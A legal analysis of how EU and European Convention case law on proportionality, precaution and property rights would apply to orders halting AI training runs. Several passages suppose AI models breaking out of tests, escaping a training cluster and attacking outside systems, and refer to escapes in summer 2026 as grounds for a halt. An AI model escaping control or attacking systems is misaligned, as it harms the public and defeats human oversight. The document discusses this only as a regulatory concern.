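The standard proportionality test comes from *Fedesa* (1990). Makers and sellers of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on giving certain growth hormones to farm animals, arguing that science had shown five of them to be safe. The Court of Justice held that a ban must be appropriate and necessary, that the authority must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, and that the ban's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aim. But because the legislature had wide discretion over farm policy, the Court would strike down the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate"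 for its aim. It upheld the ban and accepted that an important aim can justify substantial losses for some traders.

The Court still uses this formula when the legislature makes political choices on complex subjects. The formula would help the Council defend a regulation that paused large training runs across the EU.

When EU judges review a Commission decision against a single company, they check the facts, the procedure and the reasons, and look for manifest errors, but they do not repeat the technical assessment. These checks can decide a case. In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, identified four critical areas of concern about the insecticide cypermethrin. The Commission renewed its approval in 2021 and later refused an environmental group's request to review that decision. In December 2025, in *PAN Europe*, the Court of Justice partly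 annulled the refusal. It criticised the General Court for not explaining why another assessment should prevail over EFSA's, or which measures would reduce the risk enough to depart from EFSA's findings.

In that case the Commission had been too lenient, but the duty to deal carefully with expert findings also applies when the Commission is too strict. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* accordingly treats precaution as both a reason for the institutions to act and a limit on their discretion. If the AI Act's scientific panel found a model safe enough to remain on the market and the Commission withdrew it anyway, the developer should centre its case on that disagreement.

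### What the precautionary principle requires

The precautionary principle lets an authority act before anyone has proved a danger. The EU treaties mention it only for environmental policy, but the courts also apply it to health. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld the ban on British beef exports imposed during the mad cow crisis. It held that EU institutions need not wait until a risk's "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent (Ferri, Nordic Journal of European Law, 2025). The Court later relied on precaution in a pandemic case, *Nordic Info* (2023).

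No court has yet applied the precautionary principle to an AI model. A developer might argue that it applies only to food and medicine, but OpenAI and Anthropic would find that argument hard to make because both signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code recognises the principle's importance for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

In its final *Pfizer* judgment of September 2002, the General Court upheld the ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, although the danger remained unproved. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority may not act on "mere conjecture" or insist on zero risk, but it needs to show only some probability of harm. Before acting, it must obtain as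 thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. It then decides, as a political matter, how much risk is acceptable.

The Council had gone against the advice of its own scientific committee. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that an authority may do so if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the committee's. The Council had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis and on a new Danish study of live rats. The court also gave weight to the virtual irreversibility of antibiotic resistance.

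In the parallel case of *Alpharma*, the Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee about it. The court upheld that ban too, because the institutions already knew enough about related antibiotics. An authority could cite this ruling and tests of an earlier model to halt its successor during training, when nobody can fully test it. The developer would reply that two models from the same company can differ greatly in their training data and safeguards.

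On these principles, the following evidence would probably justify at least a short halt:

- a repeatable test in which the model helped people without specialist training complete a dangerous step that they otherwise could not;
- logs showing that the model broke out of a test and attacked real systems, together with reasons to think it could happen again;
- for a model in training, dangerous results from an intermediate copy, supported by tests of the previous version.

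A survey in which researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction would not by itself justify a halt, because it does not connect the halted model to any particular harm. A worrying result that other laboratories have not yet reproduced might justify stopping a run for a few weeks while they repeat the test, but not for a year. The developer's own safety reports may be the authority's best evidence, because the developer can hardly dismiss them as conjecture.

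The Court of Justice explained in *Pesce* (2016) that the authority must also review the measure as evidence changes. *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that blocks the sap-carrying vessels of plants, had reached southern Italy's olive groves by 2013. The Commission tightened its measures as the disease spread, and in 2015 it required the felling of every potential host plant within 100 metres of an infected one, including plants that looked healthy. Olive growers challenged this, but the Court found the felling proportionate and justified by precaution, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Commission peut obliger les États membres à enlever tous les végétaux* (2016).

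Dufour (2018), in *Between European Precaution and National Compensation*, reports that the Court judged the felling rule on the information available when the Commission adopted it, but expected the Commission to adapt the rule to new information. Yves Bot, the advocate general who advised the Court, thought that new facts could not make an old decision invalid but could make it unlawful to keep enforcing it. The Court did not take up this idea. A developer that repairs its model during a halt should therefore challenge any refusal to lift the order.

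### Two rulings on one farmer's maize

In 2013 Italy banned the cultivation of MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, and others planted it anyway and faced prosecution. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether precaution could justify such an emergency measure, as EUbusiness reported. In September 2017 the Court held that it could not in these circumstances, because EU law on genetically modified food allowed emergency measures only where a serious risk was evident. Italy had no scientific reason for its ban, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Italy’s GMO corn ban unlawful, European Union court rules* (2017).

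This ruling would help a developer if a statute set its own threshold for a halt. For example, interim measures under the Commission's AI regulation require urgency and an apparent infringement, and the Commission could not use the precautionary principle to avoid proving them.

In 2015 the EU began letting member states ask the Commission to exclude their territory from a genetically modified crop's authorisation without giving a reason, provided the authorisation holder did not object within 30 days. Monsanto, which held the authorisation for MON 810 maize, did not object to Italy's request. Fidenato kept planting the maize, and the authorities destroyed his crops and fined him €50,000.

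On 5 February 2026 the Court of Justice upheld the procedure and the Italian ban (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026). It found no interference with Monsanto's business freedom, because the company had tacitly consented. Fidenato could not rely on Article 16 either, because it gives third parties no right to use a prohibited product. If Monsanto had objected, Italy would have needed compelling grounds and a proportionate measure.

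Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, sees the judgment as part of a shift away from a model centred on science. But the judgment gives an authority little help against a developer that objects, because Monsanto's consent was decisive. A developer should therefore put its objections in writing even if it complies, especially if it offers the Commission a voluntary pause to end a dispute under Article 93, because a court might later treat the pause as the developer's own choice. The ruling also weakens the position of customers who built products on a withdrawn model. Even if they can bring a case, they may have no right under Article 16 to keep using the model.

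### If rivals abroad continue

A halt order must be suitable, meaning that it contributes to its aim. The developer would say that stopping one European run achieves nothing if companies in the United States or China keep training similar models. In *Pesce*, however, the Court accepted a 100-metre radius even though scientists suspected that the insects carrying the bacterium might fly further, and that wind and people might also spread it. A measure can therefore be suitable even if it only partly reduces a danger.

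Whether a local halt works depends on where the danger comes from. If the authority fears that a model will escape from a German cluster during training, stopping the run removes that danger whatever foreign companies do. If it fears that criminals will soon have access to a tool for designing pathogens, stopping one developer does little when the criminals can get equivalent help elsewhere. Order A is also weak against cyberattacks because it covers only the EU market. A criminal outside the EU could still use the withdrawn model to attack a European hospital.

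The authority must also act consistently. The Council banned four antibiotics and left four others on the market, but it could explain the distinction because the banned ones belonged to classes also used to treat people. An authority that halts one model and leaves a similar one on sale needs an equally good explanation, such as a dangerous ability that only the halted model showed in tests. Anthropic objected to the American directive of June 2026 on similar grounds.

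The developer might also argue that a halt makes the world less safe by helping less careful rivals take the lead. That is hard to prove, so judges would probably defer to the authority on this, unless it had ignored evidence that the group would move the run abroad. The group could copy its saved model to a foreign cluster and resume there, and the halt would then have little effect beyond Germany.

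### Isolation, monitoring or a cap on computing power

Necessity is the most promising step for a developer, who can accept that the danger is serious and still argue for a milder measure, provided that measure would work as well as the halt. Sky suggested that broadcasters pay more for its clips. The Court agreed that this would restrict Sky less, but rejected it because higher prices could stop poorer broadcasters from showing the clips.

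| Alternative to stopping the run | What it could prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: no link between the cluster and any outside network | Escape and attacks on outside systems | Theft by an insider, and dangers after release |
| Outside monitoring: independent experts test saved copies at agreed points | Unnoticed growth of a dangerous ability | Abilities that the tests miss or that emerge between tests |
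| A cap on computing power | Part of the model's further gain in ability | Dangers already present, and gains from better data or methods |

Isolating the cluster is the strongest alternative to a halt while a model is still in training and has no customers. After the escapes of summer 2026, though, a developer's promise to do this would carry little weight. The developer would have a stronger case if it physically disconnected the cluster and let the authority inspect it.

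Monitoring addresses a different danger from isolation, because an isolated model can still become able to help design a weapon. If experts have a reliable test for that ability, they can stop the run when the model approaches it. Without such a test, the authority can argue that a halt is the only safe choice until experts develop one.

A cap on computing power is a partial halt. If the training run had used 40% of its planned computing power when the authority acted, a cap at 60% would let the group complete a third of the remaining work. The AI Act already uses computing power as a rough measure of risk, since it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. But a cap would be a poor response if the authority already had evidence that the current version of the model was dangerous.

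The group should propose isolation and monitoring together, because each covers a gap in the other. It should submit the proposal before the order or, in an emergency, within days of it, and include a technical plan, named inspectors and an agreed point at which the run would stop. The authority would then have to explain why the plan was inadequate.

### Weighing the loss against the danger

If no milder measure would work as well, judges weigh the developer's loss against the order's aim. *Fedesa* and *Pfizer* suggest that a court would accept the group's €270 million loss under order B to prevent a credible threat to many lives.

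The authority's best argument is again that an attack would be irreversible, whereas the group would lose only three months. The authority could add that it needs those months to test the model and replace its suspicion with evidence. A court would be more likely to accept this if the authority had already scheduled the tests.

The developer should focus on the authority's reasons for rejecting alternatives. Continuing the run in isolation and under supervision might have been almost as safe as stopping it, at a fraction of the cost. If the authority's file contains no serious analysis of that option, the judges can annul the order without deciding whether the model is dangerous. A first halt of 90 days would probably survive if the file does contain such an analysis and independent experts support it.

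### A 90-day halt and an open-ended ban

The outcome is less predictable if the EU bans all training runs above a certain size until further notice, at the same cost to the group of €3 million a day.

| | 90-day halt of one run | Open-ended ban on all large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the group | €270 million | About €1.1 billion a year, or 5.5% of turnover |
| Essence of business freedom | Intact | Arguable for a company that only trains large models |
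| Evidence needed | A credible danger from this run | A credible danger from large runs as a class |
| Main weakness | Other companies may continue | It also stops harmless runs |
| Likely standard of review | Facts, reasons and manifest error | Manifestly inappropriate, if the legislature adopts it |

Judges give the legislature more freedom than an authority that acts against one company, so the broader measure could receive the more lenient review. *Pesce* would also help to defend it. In that case, the Commission could have even healthy trees felled within 100 metres of an infected one, because nobody could reliably tell which trees carried the disease. The EU could argue that nobody can tell in advance which large run will produce a dangerous model, and that a computing threshold can serve the same purpose as the radius.

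But the felling rule applied only near a known infection, and it had exceptions. In most of Lecce, the worst-affected province, the authorities could contain the disease without clearing every tree around an infected one. A halt on a class of training runs worldwide would have no such geographic limit, and some large runs, such as those for weather forecasting, may pose no comparable danger. Developers could cite the *Klubrádió* judgment. Hungarian law automatically denied renewal to any broadcaster that had repeatedly broken the rules, even if its breaches were minor. The Court of Justice found this disproportionate because the regulator could not assess how serious each case was. The ruling applied the proportionality requirement in EU telecoms law, but a ban on every large run, whatever its purpose or safeguards, is open to the same criticism.

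An open-ended ban would also become harder to defend over time. The EU could rely on gaps in the science at first, but two years later it would have to show that it had tried to fill them and had considered any new safeguards. The ban would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if the legislature gave it an expiry date, required fresh scientific advice before each renewal, and let developers apply for an exemption if they can show that a particular run is safe.

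## How courts judged business closures in the COVID-19 pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, European governments closed shops, restaurants and sports facilities by emergency order, and many owners and customers challenged the closures in court. These cases are the best available evidence of how judges respond when a government stops lawful business because of a new and poorly understood danger. French courts issued urgent rulings within days in 2020, but final judgments often came long after the measures had expired.

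In the leading final rulings, governments mostly won on proportionality. They lost when they used the wrong law, could not explain why they let some businesses stay open, or banned conduct that posed little risk.

| Ruling | Measure | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague Municipal Court, April 2020 | Bans on most retail sales and on free movement | About a month, in successive versions | Annulled |
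| Austrian Constitutional Court, July 2020 | Closure of most shops over 400 square metres | 14 to 30 April 2020 | Unlawful |
| Spanish Constitutional Court, July 2021 | Home confinement and business closures | From 14 March 2020, with later easing | Confinement annulled, closures largely upheld |
| German Constitutional Court, November 2021 and March 2022 | Curfews, contact limits and restaurant closures | Late April to June 2021 | Upheld |
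| German Federal Administrative Court, November 2022 | Saxony's closure of restaurants and sports facilities | 20 April to 3 May 2020 | Upheld |
| German Federal Administrative Court, November 2022 | Bavaria's stay-at-home rule | 1 to 19 April 2020 | Unlawful |
| EU Court of Justice, December 2023 | Belgium's ban on non-essential travel to high-risk countries | Three days in July 2020 for Sweden | Allowed in principle |

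These cases are not a representative sample, so they do not show how often challenges succeeded. In *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*, Berger (2022) observes that German courts upheld the containment policy and put life and health before individual liberties even where the science was uncertain.

### Orders with the wrong legal basis

Ondřej Dostál, an expert in healthcare law, challenged four Czech health ministry measures as "arbitrary, chaotic and incomprehensible", according to Radio Prague International's *Prague court cancels anti-coronavirus restrictions on free movement, retail sales*. The ministry had issued them under a public health law. DW's *'Long live freedom!'* reported that the Prague Municipal Court, ruling at first instance, held that the government could restrict basic rights in this way only under the country's crisis legislation. The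 ruling therefore did not depend on how dangerous the virus was.

According to Expats.cz's *Prague court cancels Czech anti-coronavirus measures on free movement, retail sales*, the Prague court delayed the effect of its ruling by four days, which gave the government time to readopt the restrictions under the Crisis Act. The Czech Ministry of Health (2020) then cancelled its movement ban, noting that the government had decided on a crisis measure "of similar content". An AI developer that defeats a halt because it lacked a legal basis could likewise face a new one within days if another authority has the necessary power. If no authority has that power under existing law, parliament has to pass a new law, which gives the developer much more time.

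Spain's Constitutional Court distinguished between restricting a right and suspending it. The government had confined people to their homes under a "state of alarm", which it can declare by itself for 15 days. In judgment 148/2021, the court held by six votes to five that the confinement suspended freedom of movement, and that a suspension requires a "state of exception", which the lower house must approve in advance. The court upheld the business closures as restrictions that the state of alarm allowed, but struck down the health minister's power to extend them to other activities.

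A 90-day halt of one training run is more like the Spanish business closures than the confinement, since the developer can carry on its other work. But an emergency decree that let a minister add more models to the halt at will would be open to the same objection as the Spanish minister's power.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court was more lenient. Saxony had closed restaurants and sports facilities under a federal law that gave a general power to take "necessary protective measures" against infectious diseases. The court accepted this broad power because a legislature cannot foresee every new disease, according to the judgment reproduced in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Infektionsschutzrecht* (2023). It added that parliament may have to specify the permitted measures and the conditions for each once scientists understand a pathogen better, have suitable indicators of the danger and know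 enough about which measures work. Germany had not reached that point by early May 2020.

If the authority behind order B relied on this ruling, the developer would answer that dangerous AI models are no longer unforeseeable, since the EU legislated on their systemic risks in 2024. The authority's best reply is that experts still have not agreed on how to tell when a model becomes too dangerous to train, so parliament could not yet write precise conditions.

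### Unequal treatment and missing records

When Austria began to reopen its shops on 14 April 2020, most could open only if their customer area was no larger than 400 square metres, but DIY stores and garden centres could open whatever their size. The Constitutional Court faulted the health minister's regulation because the minister's file did not show what information had led to the rule, and because nothing justified favouring DIY stores and garden centres over other large shops. The court could decide the case without determining how much infection large shops cause.

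A government can correct poor record-keeping in its next order. In March 2022 the same court upheld an all-day lockdown for unvaccinated people and found the decision to impose it sufficiently documented (VfGH, 2022).

Czech courts also required the government to explain closures. In February 2021, at the request of 63 senators, the Constitutional Court annulled some restrictions on shops because the government had not justified the restrictions thoroughly. It objected to the selection of shops that could stay open, according to Visegrad Group's *Czech top court annuls some Covid restrictions on retail* (2021). The Supreme Administrative Court found the closure of swimming pools and gyms illegal because the health ministry had not sufficiently explained why it was necessary, Radio Prague International reported in *Court rules closure of swimming pools, sports facilities and fitness centres*.

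The European Court of Human Rights made a similar comparison in a Swiss case, which Jens Elo Rytter, a law professor in Copenhagen, discusses in the Nordic Journal of European Law. Switzerland's ban on demonstrations had prevented a Geneva trade union organisation from holding its 1 May events in 2020. In 2022 the judges ruled by four votes to three that the ban breached freedom of assembly. They found it hard to accept a complete ban on demonstrations when people could still work together in factories and offices. But in November 2023 the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible because the union had not exhausted Swiss remedies.

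If only one developer is halted, it could rely on all these rulings. It should ask for the authority's file as it stood on the day of the order and look for any comparison with rival models. If the authority said that it had tested only the halted model and had no comparable information about the others, it would have to explain why it had not tested them, especially if public evaluations had found similar abilities in those models.

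### Closures judged on proportionality

Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 applied automatically in any district with more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people over seven days. Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’* describes its measures, which included contact limits and a curfew from 10 p.m. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) that pandemic measures must meet the ordinary constitutional standards "in every respect".

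They nevertheless applied those standards leniently. Because scientific knowledge was still tentative, parliament only had to make a "context-appropriate and tenable assessment" of the available information (quoted in Froese, *Judicial Restraint or Activism?*). The restrictions met this test. In March 2022 the court refused to hear a restaurant owner's complaint about the same law and confirmed that closing restaurants was proportionate. Most German restaurants had already been unable to serve guests indoors since early November 2020, so even a long series of closures did not make the restrictions disproportionate.

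The Constitutional Court based this leeway on parliament's strong democratic mandate, which a regulator that halts one AI model does not have. But the Federal Administrative Court later gave a Saxon state ministry similar leeway in assessing the facts.

In the Saxon case, a resident argued that the state could have allowed restaurants to serve a limited number of guests outdoors, without alcohol. Saxony had relied on the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which rated the danger as high. According to the institute's data, 14% of patients became severely ill and 5% critically ill, and up to 70% of the population might become infected. No vaccine existed. The court let Saxony use the institute's assessment like an expert report. The resident could demand another expert only by presenting facts that seriously undermined that assessment, and had not done so.

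The court then applied the usual steps, each in a form that favoured the state:

- A measure is suitable if it may help. The court intervenes only if the state's forecast lacks a sound factual basis or is implausible.
- A milder alternative counts only if it would clearly be as effective in every respect. Limited outdoor service did not qualify, because people cannot wear masks while eating and may not keep their distance.
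- The loss must not be out of proportion to the benefit. Saxony's closures could threaten a business's survival, but financial aid softened the blow and the state kept the rules under review.

The closure of golf courses came closest to being ruled unlawful. The lower court had accepted that their open spaces greatly reduced the risk of infection, but players still met in shared areas. The federal judges found Saxony's assessment "still" plausible for that early period.

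Bavaria lost before the same judges on the same day. Its rule let people leave home only for accepted reasons, which did not include sitting outdoors alone or with their own household. The judges objected to this exclusion but not to stay-at-home orders in general, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Urteilsbegründung des Bundesverwaltungsgerichts zu vorläufigen Ausgangsbeschränkungen liegt jetzt vor* (2023). Bavaria could not plausibly explain what it gained by keeping people indoors when limiting contacts would have been milder.

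A developer could use this ruling to challenge a single part of an order. Suppose order B also banned the group from running safety tests on a saved copy of its model in an isolated laboratory. That ban would do little to prevent harm and could delay finding a fix, so a court could strike it down and leave the training halt in place.

The type of right also mattered. In June 2023 the Federal Administrative Court found Saxony's ban on assemblies disproportionate (Omnilex, *Untersagung von Versammlungen anlässlich der Corona-Pandemie*, 2023). The ban was in the same regulation as the restaurant closures and applied during the same two weeks, so the state faced the same uncertainty about the virus in both cases. Judges were less willing to accept a near-total ban on political protest than the closure of a business. This supports pleading freedom of research or expression alongside business freedom.

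### The travel ban in Nordic Info

The EU Court of Justice took a similarly lenient view in *Nordic Info*. Belgium banned non-essential travel to countries it classified as "red" because of their infection rates. It classified Sweden as red on 12 July 2020 and moved it to orange three days later. By then Nordic Info, a travel agency, had cancelled all its summer trips to Sweden. It sued Belgium for compensation, and the Belgian court asked whether EU law allowed such a ban.

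The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *COVID-19* (2023) that a member state could ban non-essential travel to contain the pandemic, provided that the rules were clear, reasoned, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and that people could challenge them in court. *The Legality of Covid-19 Travel Restrictions in an ‘Area without Internal Frontiers’* (Delhomme, 2024) explains that, on proportionality, the Court considered the uncertainty at the time, the views of scientists and the World Health Organization, and the similar measures that other states were taking. In view of the precautionary principle, the Court doubted that masks, distancing and regular testing would have worked as well. Belgium had also banned only non-essential travel and lifted the ban for each country when that country's classification improved. The Court left the final assessment to the Belgian judge.

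The travel agency lost a whole season because of a three-day classification, but this loss did not make the Court doubt the ban. An AI developer may likewise lose customers for much longer than a halt lasts. *Nordic Info* suggests that such knock-on losses carry limited weight if the measure is short and the authority reviews it regularly.

### Hindsight and the duty to learn

National judges assessed each measure on what the government knew when it acted, as the Court of Justice did in *Pesce*, the case about felled olive trees. In a Bavarian restaurant case published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that a lawful prediction of danger remains lawful even if later evidence shows that there was no danger. Austria's Constitutional Court took the same approach in a lockdown ruling published by the legal database JUSLINE. If an authority halted an AI model on good evidence and three months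 of testing then showed the model to be harmless, the halt would still have been lawful for as long as the prediction of danger was reasonable.

National judges also expected governments to keep reviewing their measures. As early as spring 2020, Bavaria's highest administrative court required the state to monitor continuously whether its restrictions were still necessary, and said the test would probably become stricter the longer they lasted. In another Bavarian case, a restaurant cited the Constitutional Court to argue that a state loses some of its leeway if it fails to gather evidence (Gesetze Bayern (2025)). An AI authority is especially exposed to this argument because it can test a halted model in a laboratory, while a government could learn how restaurants spread a virus only by studying outbreaks or reopening some restaurants.

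### Should judges hold back in an emergency?

Legal scholars disagree about whether judges deferred too much. Rytter gives several reasons for judicial restraint in a crisis: a mistake may be disastrous, the government must act fast, protecting the population is its first responsibility, and it has more expertise than a court. But he starts from the principle that courts review government action, so anyone who wants them to hold back has to justify it. Emergencies are also when governments restrict rights most severely, and there are historical reasons to fear unchecked power.

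He therefore thinks how much judges defer should depend on the question. They should defer most on facts and predictions, such as whether a threat exists and which measures would contain it. They have less reason to defer on discrimination, arbitrariness and the weighing of interests, which are legal judgments, and the least reason to defer on fair procedure.

The pandemic rulings broadly fit this pattern. Saxony successfully defended its closures on scientific grounds, while Austria lost because of unequal treatment and inadequate record-keeping. Under Rytter's approach, a judge reviewing a halt order would defer to the authority on how dangerous a model is, but check closely whether the authority heard the developer and treated rivals alike.

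Critics of the emergency-brake rulings think this leaves too little protection. Froese reports their complaint that the Constitutional Court gave parliament so much room that proportionality no longer effectively limited even massive restrictions. A structural reason, she argues, is that the constitution values life so highly that almost any measure protecting it looks acceptable when judges weigh the interests. On EU travel restrictions, *Laws of Fear in the EU* makes the related argument that the precautionary principle transforms the proportionality test. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, in *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls*, considers *Nordic Info* deferential to national governments, whereas Delhomme finds that it struck a satisfactory balance.

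Froese does not see the German court as simply passive. When it upheld the school closures, it also recognised a right to school education for the first time. The court can also be strict about what counts as an emergency. In November 2023 it struck down a budget law that moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority to a climate fund, because the government had not shown the necessary causal link between the emergency and the borrowing. A developer could cite this ruling if an authority used an emergency power mainly to pursue a long-term industrial policy.

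The Bavarian ruling weakens the claim that proportionality had stopped limiting governments, but it supports the critics on timing. The judges ruled in November 2022, more than two and a half years after the rule had ended. People who had paid fines for sitting outdoors alone or with their household could reclaim the money, but the ruling came too late to restore their freedom during the weeks the rule applied.

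The critics are right that the final weighing of interests rarely helps a challenger when lives are at stake, so a developer has the best chance of winning at the earlier steps of the test.

### How far the pandemic cases apply to AI

The most important difference in the state's favour is that the developer may itself be the source of the danger. Most closed restaurants had no infected guests, and their owners had done nothing to cause the pandemic. German law has traditionally distinguished between people who cause a danger and bystanders, from whom the state may demand less. A developer whose model has broken out of a test and attacked outside systems can hardly claim to be a bystander. This argument is weaker if the authority only fears what an unfinished model might become.

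The evidence is usually weaker in an AI case. By April 2020, governments could point to deaths, hospital admissions and test results. The Robert Koch Institute had a statutory duty to collect and analyse such data, which is one reason the court trusted it. An authority that fears an AI-designed pathogen has no comparable record of harm and may have to rely on laboratory tests and expert forecasts. The AI Act's scientific panel could give the Commission independent advice, but a German authority acting under an emergency statute would need to find a body with similar standing. A court without such advice might appoint its own expert.

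The developer also holds much of the evidence about a model. The Saxon resident could not realistically produce epidemiological data to rival a national agency's. A developer has the model, its test logs and the engineers who built it, so it is far better placed to undermine the official assessment. But the developer's control of the evidence can help the authority too. A developer that refuses to hand over its logs can't easily complain that the authority acted on incomplete information, and a judge may suspect that the logs are unfavourable.

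The small number of businesses affected by an AI halt generally helps the developer's case. Governments needed general rules in the pandemic because they could not inspect every restaurant or identify every infected guest. An authority dealing with one training cluster can send inspectors, hear the company's arguments and design a specific restriction. Saxony also defended its statewide closures by arguing that different local rules would push customers into other areas and distort competition. Halting one company's model would have similar effects, since its customers could switch to a rival, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

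Order B offers no financial aid, which also counts against it, though less strongly. In the Saxon judgment, the court counted such aid in the state's favour. A start-up facing insolvency could rely heavily on this difference. The group in the worked example could not, because it can absorb its loss, while many restaurant owners risked losing their whole business. Whether the state must pay compensation for a lawful halt is a separate question.

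The pandemic measures that courts upheld also tended to have an expiry date or a clear condition for ending them. The emergency brake stopped applying in a district once infections had stayed below the threshold for several days, and Belgium lifted its travel ban when a country's classification improved. Saxony's regulation expired after two weeks, so the state had to decide again whether to continue. Order B lasts more than six times as long. If the order does not specify which test result or safeguard would end the halt early, the developer can argue that the authority has not limited it to what is necessary. The authority could largely remove this objection by reviewing the order every two weeks and publishing the conditions for restarting the run.

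## Property rights and the duty to protect life under the European Convention

Business owners also challenged pandemic closures at the European Court of Human Rights under the Convention's property right, Article 1 of Protocol No. 1. A temporary halt to AI development with a clear legal basis would probably survive such a challenge, because the right protects a company's existing property much more strongly than its expected future income. An order to delete a model's weights would be harder to defend without compensation. In either case, the state could also invoke its duty under Article 2 to protect people's lives.

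### What a developer owns

Judges first ask whether the applicant has a "possession", a term whose meaning does not depend on national law. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), the term covers existing assets and claims that give rise to a "legitimate expectation". Such a claim needs a sufficient basis in national law, so a mere hope is not enough.

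| Asset | Is it a possession? |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Yes |
| Rented computing capacity | Possibly, since the court has protected some leases |
| Weights of a finished model | Probably |
| Saved copy from an unfinished run | Probably, at its present value |
| Licence to operate | Yes, if the company meets its conditions |
| Established customers | Often |
| Expected profit | No, unless the company has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it |

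The Strasbourg court has not ruled on model weights. It protects patents, trade marks and copyright, but copyright in weights is doubtful because a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers. A developer could argue instead that weights are a valuable trade secret that it can license or sell. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal* (2007), the court protected an application to register the Budweiser trade mark, although registration was uncertain. A saved copy of a half-trained model is similar, because it has some value even though nobody knows whether the finished model will succeed. The right to finish the training run and sell the result is much closer to expected profit.

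Goodwill can be hard to separate from future income. When Hungary created a state monopoly on school book distribution, private distributors lost customers they had won over many years. In *Könyv-Tár v. Hungary* (2018), the court treated this clientele as a possession and found a violation. A developer whose business customers leave during a halt could make the same argument about a model already in use, but not about one it never released.

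### Pausing a run and deleting its weights

The court next classifies the interference as a deprivation of possessions, a control of their use, or an interference under the general rule, which covers anything else. The tests of lawfulness, general interest and fair balance apply in every case, but the classification strongly affects whether the state must pay compensation.

Depriving an owner of property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate, and paying nothing is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances. If the state only controls how property is used, the lack of compensation is one factor in deciding whether the measure strikes a fair balance and cannot establish a violation by itself. The owner still has the property and may profit from it later, and a state that had to pay for every restriction could hardly regulate business.

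A pause in training would almost certainly count as control of the use of property. In *Prodisotel S.A.U. and Others v. Spain* (2025), companies in the Meliá hotel group that had claimed €118 million from Spain argued that the closure of their hotels amounted to expropriation. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because the companies had kept their hotels, could still sell them and had reopened once the restrictions ended. The same would be true of a developer after a 90-day halt.

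Deletion looks more like deprivation, since nothing remains for the owner to use or sell. But the court has often classified even the destruction of property as control of use:

- In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), British authorities seized and destroyed copies of a schoolbook that a court had found obscene. The Strasbourg court accepted that states may destroy items whose use has lawfully been judged illicit and dangerous to the general interest.
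- In *Bio d'Ardennes v. Belgium* (2019), the authorities slaughtered a company's cattle to stop an infectious disease and refused compensation because the company had broken animal-health rules. The court found no violation.

These cases would help a state that ordered deletion after a developer had broken safety rules. They fit less well if the developer had complied with every rule and the authority concluded that the model was too dangerous to exist. The court has also treated permanent confiscation as deprivation of property when someone other than the owner had used the property for a crime, such as smuggling drugs in a lorry. A developer that was not at fault could cite those rulings if criminals had stolen or misused its model.

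### Lawfulness and the general interest

Any interference must have a basis in national law that is accessible, precise and foreseeable. The law may be broad, and the court expects companies to take legal advice, but the law must protect them against arbitrary decisions. The owner must also have a reasonable opportunity to challenge the measure.

The general interest is rarely in dispute. The European Court of Human Rights accepts the legislature's view of it unless that view is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and preventing deaths would easily count as a general interest. A state can still lose if it has no consistent policy. In *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008), the country's largest internet provider lost its licences because it had not reported a change of address on time. According to the Court's guide, Moldova failed to show that it had followed any genuine and consistent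 policy. An authority that halted one developer over a paperwork error but ignored the same error by others would face the same objection.

### Who bears the burden

Most property cases depend on whether the state struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. The leading case is *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). Stockholm had obtained permits to expropriate two properties and banned new construction on them. One permit lasted 23 years and the other eight, but the city never took either property. The owners could legally sell, though few people would buy a building that the city might take. By ten votes to nine, the court found a violation because the owners bore "an individual and excessive burden", which could have been legitimate only if they had been able to seek shorter time limits or claim compensation.

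A single 90-day halt is far from this situation, but a halt that the authority kept renewing without criteria for ending it would come closer. The developer would have idle equipment and could not tell investors when it would be able to resume work. In *Uzan and Others v. Turkey* (2019), the court objected to asset freezes that lasted about ten years and applied automatically, without regular review of each person's case.

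The court asks whether the authorities could reasonably have used a milder measure, but the state does not necessarily lose just because one existed. The state may choose between measures if it stays within its margin of appreciation. A developer that proposes to continue in isolation therefore has a weaker argument under the Convention than under the Charter.

A short measure is not necessarily excessive either if it causes losses later. In 2008 Ireland temporarily banned fishing for mussel seed in a protected harbour. One company could not collect the young mussels it needed and lost sales two years later, when they would have matured. In *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development v. Ireland* (2018), the court found no violation of the company's property rights. A developer whose next model reaches the market late because of a halt would have a similar complaint.

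### Why the pandemic claims failed

No owner won in the European Court of Human Rights' main decisions on pandemic closures, and the earliest applicants never obtained a ruling on their property rights. In *Toromag, S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2022), five gym owners complained that the wrong authority had closed their businesses in spring 2020 and that no court could review its orders. They had not told the European Court that they had already complained to the Slovak Constitutional Court, and four of them had also not disclosed that they had received public aid. The European Court rejected all five applications as an abuse of the right to apply.

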